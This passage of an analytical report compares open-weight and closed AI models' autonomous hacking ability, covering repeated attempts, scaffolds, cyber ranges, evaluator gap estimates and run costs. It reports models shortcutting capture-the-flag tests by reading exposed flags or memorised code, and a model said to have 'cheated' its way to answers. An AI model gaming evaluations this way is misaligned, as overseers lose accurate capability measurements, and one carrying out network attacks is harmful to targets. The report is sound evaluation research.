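Because the number of attempts does not appear in this formula, more attempts raise the chance that the user accepts one but not the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. If p is 10% and f is 1%, about 91% of accepted attempts are correct. On a harder task, where p is 0.1% and f is still 1%, only about 9% are.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed basic tests, then checked it against more thorough ones. Weaker models produced more programs that passed only the basic tests. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they assigned a penalty to each false success, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and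 it could be zero if a false success did more harm than a real one did good.

A second model may not be a reliable verifier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A checking model may therefore approve errors it would have made itself. The lack of a reliable check is a larger obstacle in biology and persuasion than in hacking.

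A successful hack often produces clear evidence that it worked, such as a decrypted message or access to a restricted file. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that this makes offensive security unusually well suited to inference scaling. Financial rewards also favor scaling, because an attacker who expects a large payment can afford many failed attempts.

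Flags are imperfect verifiers in security exercises because a correct flag proves that the model found the hidden string, but not that it carried out the intended attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models, including the open-weight GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They found evidence of a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. In other cases, the model read a flag that the exercise had left exposed, remembered it from training or worked it out without visibly attacking anything. Counting only flags with a demonstrated exploit lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%.

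That reduction probably overstates the problem a little. Milner and colleagues used language models to judge the logs, and security researchers who rechecked a sample disagreed with about 13% of the verdicts that no exploit occurred. Working out a flag by reasoning can also be a legitimate solution. But extra attempts give a model more chances to find a shortcut as well as the exploit, so some of the rise in pass@k on these exercises may not carry over to a target without shortcuts.

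### Targets that reset and targets that remember

A downloaded file is a resettable target because someone analysing it can start again with a fresh copy after every failure. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is non-resettable, because each failure affects later attempts. Wei and colleagues call these environments "non-stateful" and "stateful", and treat the stateful case as allowing only one attempt. For such a target, the relevant measure is pass@1.

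Many real targets fall somewhere in between. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failure has a chance d of ending the attacker's access for good. The overall chance of success, with no other limit on attempts, is then:

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has some chance of being detected, which stops the attacker from trying again. If failures are never detected, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If each failure has a 20% chance of being detected, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 36%, and at 50% it falls to 18%. Even fairly unreliable detection can remove most of the benefit of repetition.

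Wallace and colleagues draw the same distinction for their estimate of 367 attempts. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-resourced group working in an isolated environment, for example searching open-source code for flaws, but think it would likely deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Evaluators reset cyber ranges before every run, but an intrusion would leave traces on the real networks they simulate. Claude Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 runs of The Last Ones therefore suggest a roughly 60% chance of success on the first try. The near-certainty of at least one success in ten runs would matter only to an attacker who could start afresh each time.

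The protection also applies to each target separately. An attacker may have only one chance at a particular company, but a criminal willing to attack any of a hundred similar companies has a hundred chances. Shared defences can narrow that difference if an alarm at one company also alerts the others.

### The Princeton-led study

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, tested how much a small amount of compute could improve an existing agent without help from a stronger model or a human expert. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in a published scaffold. Their main benchmark was InterCode CTF, which has 100 exercises from a high-school competition. They removed 10 broken exercises, set aside 54 for development and kept 36 for the test.

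The unmodified agent had an average pass@1 of 0.58 on the 36 test tasks. The researchers then allowed 8 H100 GPU-hours, which means eight hours on one of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or one hour on eight of them. At the cloud prices they used, this cost less than $36. They tested five kinds of change:

- more attempts at each task
- more rounds of interaction within each attempt
- revised task instructions
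- further training on the model's own successes
- a redesigned workflow

The best option raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 0.58 to at least 0.81, or from about 21 of the 36 tasks to about 29. The budget covered the whole test set, which works out to a cost of about a dollar per task. A single pass over the tasks took about 1.1 GPU-hours, so the improved result used roughly seven times the compute of the baseline.

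Revising the instructions produced the largest gain, more than repeating the same attempt did. A user could therefore exceed the pass@k score measured by plain repetition. A longer round of further training improved first attempts on the development tasks, but the model's answers became less varied, so it gained less from many attempts.

Most of the improvement that took little compute depended on being able to reset the target and try again. For targets that allow only one attempt, the remaining options were to make that attempt longer or to prepare in advance with further training. Longer attempts stopped helping after 40 rounds, and the further training, including evaluation, used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours.

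The tasks were easy, which limits how far the result extends. A model that already solves more than half of a set of high-school exercises probably has a reasonable chance on many of the others, so repeated attempts work well. Wei and colleagues also found gains from more and longer attempts on two harder benchmarks, NYU CTF and Cybench, though with diminishing returns. OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts for professional-level exercises suggests that the compute needed can rise steeply with difficulty.

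The model is also old. When Milner and colleagues tested six 2026 models on InterCode, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of its runs. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but a typical new model now does about as well in one attempt as the older one did with the full 8 GPU-hours. The 40% gain can't apply to such a model, because a score of 79% can rise by at most 27% in relative terms. Similarly, Dhakal and colleagues found that a second run raised coverage by about 11 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 3 for the newer GPT-5.5, which had already solved 92% of the exercises. Stronger models still benefit from repeated attempts, but on harder tasks.

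The small test set adds uncertainty, since each task is worth almost 3 percentage points. The study's confidence intervals reflect variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. If the 36 tasks were a random sample of similar exercises, the 95% margin around the baseline could be as large as 16 points either way. The gain is less uncertain, because the researchers compared versions of the agent on the same tasks.

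Two features of the comparison make the gain look larger. The baseline is the success rate of one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The researchers also chose the best setting for each kind of change after seeing its results on the test tasks, and a real user would not know the best setting in advance. The exact figure of 40% so deserves little weight, but there is much better support for the study's broader conclusion that a single attempt with a standard scaffold understates what someone with a few dollars and a reliable verifier can get from an open-weight model.

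### How much is due to the scaffold

AISI could not precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model in its study of long runs, partly because the two don't simply add up. Suppose an old model scores 20% in a basic scaffold and 30% in a better one, while a new model scores 50% and 70%. The better scaffold adds 10 points to the old model and 20 to the new one. Of the rise from 20% to 70%, 10 points appear only when the new model and the better scaffold are used together, so they can't be assigned to either one alone.

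Liu and colleagues found this kind of interaction in public results from SWE-bench Verified. In six of nine comparisons, each involving two scaffolds and two models, the advantage of one scaffold over the other changed significantly with the model. In some cases, the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for the other. Applying a fixed correction for the scaffold therefore can't reveal a model's true ability.

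In the same analysis, the fitted difference between the best and worst scaffolds was 37.6 percentage points, compared with 47.9 points between the best and worst models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of 500 problems, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. These figures come from submissions by different teams, and a team with a better scaffold may also have spent more effort or money on its entry. The fitted estimates are based on only 20 combinations of model and scaffold.

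A poor scaffold can badly limit a model's performance, but switching between well-developed scaffolds may make little difference. *daVinci-Env* (2026) tested coding models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters in two popular scaffolds, SWE-Agent and OpenHands. The choice of scaffold changed the score by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1 point for the larger.

Dhakal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hacking. They compared ordinary coding agents with systems built for security testing, matching the underlying models as closely as they could. All the models were closed.

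| Comparison on 104 web exercises | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Codex and the specialised MAPTA, both with GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 9.6 points |
| Plain Codex and the specialised PentestGPT V2, both with GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% | 5.2 points |
| Plain Codex with GPT-5 and with GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 92.3% | 25.0 points |

The newer model, GPT-5.5, added far more than either specialised scaffold. Some of its advantage came from raising the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per exercise. But it solved 86% of the exercises for $0.75 or less each, so most of the gain remains at the lower limit. The comparison with the specialised systems is weaker, because Dhakal and colleagues used those systems' published scores instead of running them again. The exercises are also public, so newer models may have seen discussions of them in training.

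The choice of general-purpose coding agent also mattered. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 exercises on its first pass, while two other agents solved 57 and 58. That difference is larger than the gain from either specialised system. With either version of the security-specific instructions that the researchers tried, Codex solved fewer exercises over two passes than with its defaults, and cost more.

Repetition could make up for a simpler scaffold. Over two passes, plain Codex solved 77.9% of the exercises with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly more than the specialised systems' published results. With GPT-5, however, two full passes cost about two and a half times as much as MAPTA's run. A second pass is also possible only if the target resets, so repetition can't replace a better scaffold against a target that allows one attempt.

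Some additions to a scaffold bring little or no improvement. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss generate several options at each step and choose among them, but neither this nor any other extra method they tried added more than four percentage points. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and that others have had more success with elaborate ones.

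People can keep improving the scaffold around an open-weight model after its release, even if nobody retrains the weights. In Liu and colleagues' data, one team submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the team's own scaffold on three dates, and the entries solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. An open-weight model can improve in the same way, and a test at release can't measure the effect of scaffolds written later.

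## How far open-weight models get on a fixed budget

When models get the same scaffold and token budget, most of the difference between their results comes from the models themselves. British and American government evaluators used this approach in 2026 to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. They usually express the gap as the number of months between the release of an open model and that of a closed model that performs about as well.

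### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it considered likely to lead in cyber capability at their release. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each also made ten runs at The Last Ones, a cyber range, with up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the limit for an attempt at a narrow task.

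On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four difficulty levels, although the expert level has only eight tasks, so each counts for 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the strongest closed model even at the time. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

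AISI summarises the gap as 4 to 7 months. The smaller figure comes from narrow tasks and the larger from test ranges, so the spread is not a margin of error around a single estimate. AISI gives less weight to the larger figure because it has far fewer test ranges than narrow tasks.

In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months. Results from its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are consistent with that gap. CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking soon after its release in November 2025 and reported a score of 40% on Cybench, compared with 47% for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, and 74% for GPT-5.

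The gap had narrowed by mid-2026, but AISI warns that this narrowing does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated it together. They ran only a few of their tests because of the model's hosting arrangements, and they call the results preliminary.

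On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs must therefore have averaged a little over 15 steps.

One success in ten runs gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%. It does show that the model can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks autonomously if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

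The evaluation doesn't give a gap in months for Kimi K3, but AISI's earlier range results allow a rough estimate. Those results imply that Opus 4.6 would average at most about 16 steps with 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 therefore falls between Opus 4.6, from February, and Mythos Preview, from April, which puts it three to five months behind on this range.

Kimi K3 did less well at developing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but all of that was partial credit. The leading closed models achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. That result rules out a high success rate but not a low one, since a model that succeeded 7% of the time would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty.

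### What a stall means

An agent has stalled when it keeps using tokens but no longer makes progress. AISI points out that a chart of steps against tokens can't show why an agent stalled. The model may lack a skill the next step requires, or it may have the skill but be unable to sustain a long plan.

The evidence is mixed on why GLM-5.2 fell behind Opus 4.6 on the range. It matched Opus 4.6 on the 70 narrow tasks, which suggests that it had trouble linking steps together. But it also kept pace for eleven steps on the range before levelling off, which would happen if it reached a step it could not do. The narrow tasks may not test the skill that this step needs.

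Kimi K3's results are easier to interpret. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so it has every skill the attack requires, at least to some degree. Its nine failures must be at least partly due to unreliability.

More tokens may not help in either case. A model that can't perform a step will fail at it however many tokens it uses. A model that has lost its plan may get worse as the run continues, because each new action adds to the history it has to keep track of.

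Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting past a stall in the next million tokens, and this chance shrinks by a tenth with every further million. Its chance of getting past the stall is about 36% within 20 million tokens and only about 40% with unlimited tokens.

Starting a new run clears the history, which can help an agent that has lost track of its plan but not one that lacks a necessary skill. An evaluator could distinguish the two problems by testing the difficult step separately. If the model solves that step on its own but not during the full attack, the problem is probably the length of the run.

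### Why AISI and CAISI report different gaps

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On AISI's narrow tasks, the same model was five months behind. The estimates differ mainly because AISI tested only hacking, while CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

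To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance of success, these scores imply a 76% chance for Opus 4.6 and a 93% chance for GPT-5.5.

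The gap is also sensitive to the choice of tests. If GPT-5 scored about 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 in April 2026, the frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's statistical uncertainty for DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month. A different set of tests could easily shift the score by 100 points, which would change the gap by almost two months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, as it did on AISI's narrow tasks. Across all domains, it matched GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6.

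| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Similar closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
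| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

AISI and CAISI may also disagree less about DeepSeek than their headline figures suggest. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark places DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on AISI's narrow tasks between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the gap five to eight months. DeepSeek also did poorly on CAISI's hacking exercises, with an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6.

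Estimates of general capability vary just as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a different set of benchmarks into an index. On that index, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been four months behind on average, half the gap that CAISI found for DeepSeek.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much the closed models improved during those months. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier, but Mythos Preview, released only two months before GLM-5.2, was far stronger. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

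### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

Epoch AI's estimate is six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). They caution that some scores on the index are based on only a few tests.

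Much of the difference between the estimates of four months and six or seven months seems to come from the end date each one uses. March and April are six to seven months before October, when Epoch AI published its comparison, but only four to five months before GLM-5.3's release. The gap is smallest when an open-weight model comes out and grows until a better one replaces it. By October, the leading closed models had reached 171 on the same index.

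GLM-5.3 came close to the best closed models in several tests of single exploits and vulnerabilities:

- Z.ai reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a vulnerability benchmark, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.
- In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, as AsiaOne reported.
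- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai and Anthropic each have an interest in these results. Z.ai is promoting its own model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents GLM-5.3 as evidence of the spread that Anthropic had warned about.

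Z.ai's own figures show a larger gap on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3's score is still well above the 32% that Kimi K3 achieved a few weeks earlier, although different organisations ran the two tests. Epoch AI's Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 also built complete, working exploits for six releases of Firefox in a controlled test, starting from flaws that developers had fixed but whose fixes had not yet shipped to users.

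GLM-5.3 was much further behind on long attacks. Irregular gave it 13 multistage scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also closer to the closed models on separate exercises than on the range.

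Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is at a comparable stage, it is about eight months behind closed models on long attacks, roughly twice the lag CAISI estimates for cyber overall.

The improvement over GLM-5.2 also suggests that open-weight models get past a stall through changes to the model rather than a bigger budget for the old one. According to eWeek, Z.ai said that the new cyber capabilities emerged during post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

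### Reasons the tests may understate open-weight models

A user with time to adjust the set-up could plausibly do better than these tests suggest. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, and CAISI used a standard agent. Small choices can matter, as GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends. CAISI did not report a similar comparison for hacking.

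Token caps lower the scores too, but they don't seem to affect the gap between open-weight and closed models much. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

CAISI's budget for its capture-the-flag exercises looks smaller, at 1 million tokens, but it is a weighted total:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

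Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million different tokens, but rereads its history so often that its total input reaches 20 million. That comes to 830,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limit. The weighting reflects how little compute it takes to reread old text. For long runs, AISI instead counts every token read or written, which gives a total of 20.2 million, about eight times the cap on its narrow tasks.

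The comparison also favours closed models because CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Members of the public may not be able to get the same performance from those models. Safeguards hardly impeded the tests of open-weight models.

### Reasons the tests may flatter them

Public benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, because developers can train on similar problems or on the answers. V4-Pro was about level with two-month-old closed models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two sets of problems that are not public. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 percentage points on one of these, a software test called PortBench, but by only 6 on the public SWE-bench Verified. Some of that difference may be because PortBench is harder.

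Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular benchmarks at some cost to its general ability, based on an impression that the model is brittle rather than on a measurement. Irregular has more direct evidence about GLM-5.3, which it asked to find vulnerabilities that researchers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it only confirmed something the model had already found. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation probably inflates absolute scores more than it narrows the gap between open and closed models.

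AISI's private narrow tasks still put GLM-5.2 only four months behind, so benchmark tuning can't be the whole explanation for its strong results.

The Last Ones overstates models' abilities for a different reason. Its designers built a route through the network, so there is one to find if an agent searches long enough. A real network may have no such route, or only one that depends on an undiscovered flaw.

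AISI later built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the range in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The best closed models therefore no longer need planted routes. AISI has not yet reported results for open-weight models on this range, and Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones is weak evidence that an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy.

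### Cheaper models with more time

All these comparisons give each model the same number of tokens or turns, but a user with a fixed budget could give a cheaper model more of them. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, argues in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that this lets mid-range models, including open-weight ones such as GLM-5.2, overtake the leading models on some tasks. He says this didn't work six months earlier because such models got lost on long, complex tasks.

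XBOW sells security testing, so it benefits if customers believe that cheap models are dangerous. It also has more expertise in running these models than most users. CyberScoop's article gives no figures for an open-weight model beating a leading model at equal cost. The article's most detailed results are for GPT-5.5, a closed model that missed 10% of vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, compared with 40% for GPT-5.

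The argument is plausible if the cheaper model keeps improving with more tokens. With log-linear scaling, a model that costs 1/r as much per token can catch up if:

gain per doubling × log₂(r) > difference in scores at equal tokens

GPT-5.5 scored 71% on CAISI's capture-the-flag exercises, and GLM-5.2 scored 39%. If each doubling of tokens added 5.4 percentage points, as in AISI's illustrative example, GLM-5.2 would need about 55 times as many tokens to match GPT-5.5. AISI estimates that a range run with GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as one with Opus 4.6. Savings of that size pay for only about one extra doubling, which can reverse a narrow lead but not one this large.

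DeepSeek V4-Pro is a better test of Ziegler's argument, because a range run with it cost about one-seventieth as much as a run with Opus 4.6. AISI compared the two at equal tokens, so its results don't show what DeepSeek could do for the same money. Seventy runs wouldn't help if DeepSeek always stalled for lack of a skill, but if it had a 2% chance of completing the attack on each run, seventy independent runs would give it a 76% chance of completing it at least once. A test of ten runs would probably miss that ability, because all ten would fail about 82% of the time.

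## What published runs cost in money, hardware and FLOP

In AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost from about $1 to $85, depending on the model.

| Model | Weights | 100-million-token range run | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Closed | About $85 | $0.85 |
| Opus 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | $0.85 |
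| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 | $0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | About $1.19 | $0.01 |

These prices are per run, whether or not the run succeeds. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten runs. If it costs as much to run as GLM-5.2, a completed attack would cost about $460 on average. Because this estimate rests on only ten runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about $100 to more than $4,600.

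On narrow cyber tasks, AISI compared costs only where both models in a pair succeeded every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. This restriction makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the hard tasks and all spending on failed attempts.

The per-task prices are surprisingly high compared with the range prices. At $0.85 per million tokens, $15.17 would buy almost 18 million tokens, about seven times the usual limit for one attempt at a narrow task. AISI doesn't say whether a task's price covers one attempt or all five, or whether it comes from the tests with a higher limit. Short attempts also tend to cost more per token, because less of their text is earlier text reprocessed at a lower price.

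All of these figures use the model developers' advertised prices for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so it warns that real costs may differ.

### Cybench with a spending limit

Kassianik and colleagues usually capped spending at $2.10 per attempt in their three passes over Cybench. The costs cover the model's tokens but not the computers on which the agent worked.

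Their published cost per solve probably needs correcting. They divided each model's total cost by the number of challenges it solved in an average pass, but the totals appear to cover all three passes. At $2.10 per challenge, one pass over 39 challenges can cost at most about $82, but Opus 4.8 cost $94.58 with no recorded retries. The last column below is therefore the total cost divided by the number of successes in all three passes.

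| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Refused attempts | Total cost | Published cost per solve | Corrected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
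| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 | $36.63 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 | $64.58 | $3.78 | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | $1.64 | – | – |

Each model made 117 attempts, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which made 114. The cost figures for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may include failed retries.

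The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more than the closed Opus 4.8 at the same cap, for about half the total cost. Its lead over an earlier run of Opus 4.8 was 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 23. This supports Ziegler's argument that a cheap model with more tokens can overtake an expensive one. However, GPT-5.5 solved about 8 points more than DeepSeek V4 Flash and cost less. DeepSeek V4 Flash used its tools 145 times per attempt on average, compared with 21 times for GPT-5.5.

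Refusals explain the worst results in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts, which cost almost nothing, so its low cost per success is misleading. Neither DeepSeek model refused any attempts. In a later round of tests, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 87.2%, although other conditions may have changed too. Kimi K3 solved 86.3% and GLM-5.2 solved 73.5% in the same round, but Kassianik and colleagues give no costs for those runs.

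### The price of the last few successes

DeepSeek V4 Flash's results clearly show diminishing returns. The results at $0.80 and $2.10 come from the same attempts, so luck can't explain the difference between them.

Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased spending from $30.43 to $48.88 and the average number of challenges solved per pass from 29.7 to 33.7. If the costs cover one pass, each of the four extra successes cost about $4.60. If they cover three passes, successes rose from 89 to 101, and each of the 12 extra successes cost about $1.54, compared with about $0.34 for each of the first 89. In both cases, an extra success cost about four and a half times the average at the lower cap.

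The average cost understates the cost of solving a particular hard challenge. Of the 28 attempts that had not succeeded within $0.80, 12 succeeded with the larger cap and 16 still failed. Someone who will accept any success can stop early and pay close to the average, but someone who needs a specific target may have to keep paying more.

Spending more than $0.80 added 18.8 percentage points for Opus 4.8, 10.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which by $0.80 had already solved nearly everything it was going to solve.

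### Offence compared with defence

Kassianik and colleagues also tested the models on defensive work, asking them 31 questions about past intrusions that they answered by searching security logs from Splunk, a company whose software collects such records. The researchers conclude that extra spending improves results less reliably here than on Cybench. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7.

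That comparison is weak evidence about spending, because the model's total cost was $43.50 with the lower cap and only $39.29 with the higher one. Some attempts also hit a separate limit on the number of messages, which may have lowered the score.

Results for other models are mixed. Spending more than $0.80 raised GPT-5.5's score by 6.9 points on the defensive questions, a larger gain than on Cybench. Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points, but it had the highest score, 93.9%, and the lowest total cost, $28.80. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent $71.82 and scored 77.8%. The quality of the model's searches mattered more than the amount it spent.

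Offence and defence may differ because a hacking exercise gives an agent clearer feedback. An investigator that has overlooked the key record may keep collecting irrelevant ones without noticing. However, the defensive test is small, old and public. Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the logs, so it had probably seen some of the material in training.

### Why prices for the same model differ

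DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task in AISI's comparison. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, it cost about $1.29 per success, or $3.78 by their own calculation. The figures differ because AISI counted only tasks that the model always solved, at DeepSeek's advertised prices, while Kassianik and colleagues counted failed attempts, used public competition challenges and averaged the prices of three providers.

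Reread text is often the largest source of variation, because a provider may charge much less for cached tokens, whose calculations it has already stored. Suppose a 100-million-token run consists of 1 million tokens of output, 5 million of new input and 94 million of reread input. Suppose also that a provider charges $4 per million for output, $1 for new input and $0.10 for cached input:

- with caching: $4 + $5 + $9.40 = $18.40
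- without caching: $4 + $99 = $103

The second bill is more than five times as high for the same model doing the same work. AISI's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro averages about one cent per million tokens, almost certainly because the charge for cached text is very low. The same run could cost much more through a provider that doesn't offer caching.

*AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a price index, covers 1,752 listings from 44 vendors. Only about one listing in five offers caching, which saves 66% on average. Output costs 3.74 times as much as input on average, so a model that writes long explanations can be expensive even if its advertised input price is low.

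The cap also affects the cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost per success rose by about 40% when its cap went from $0.80 to $2.10, even though the model, tasks and prices stayed the same. A published cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cap, the success rate and how cached text was treated.

### A closed model on a hardened network

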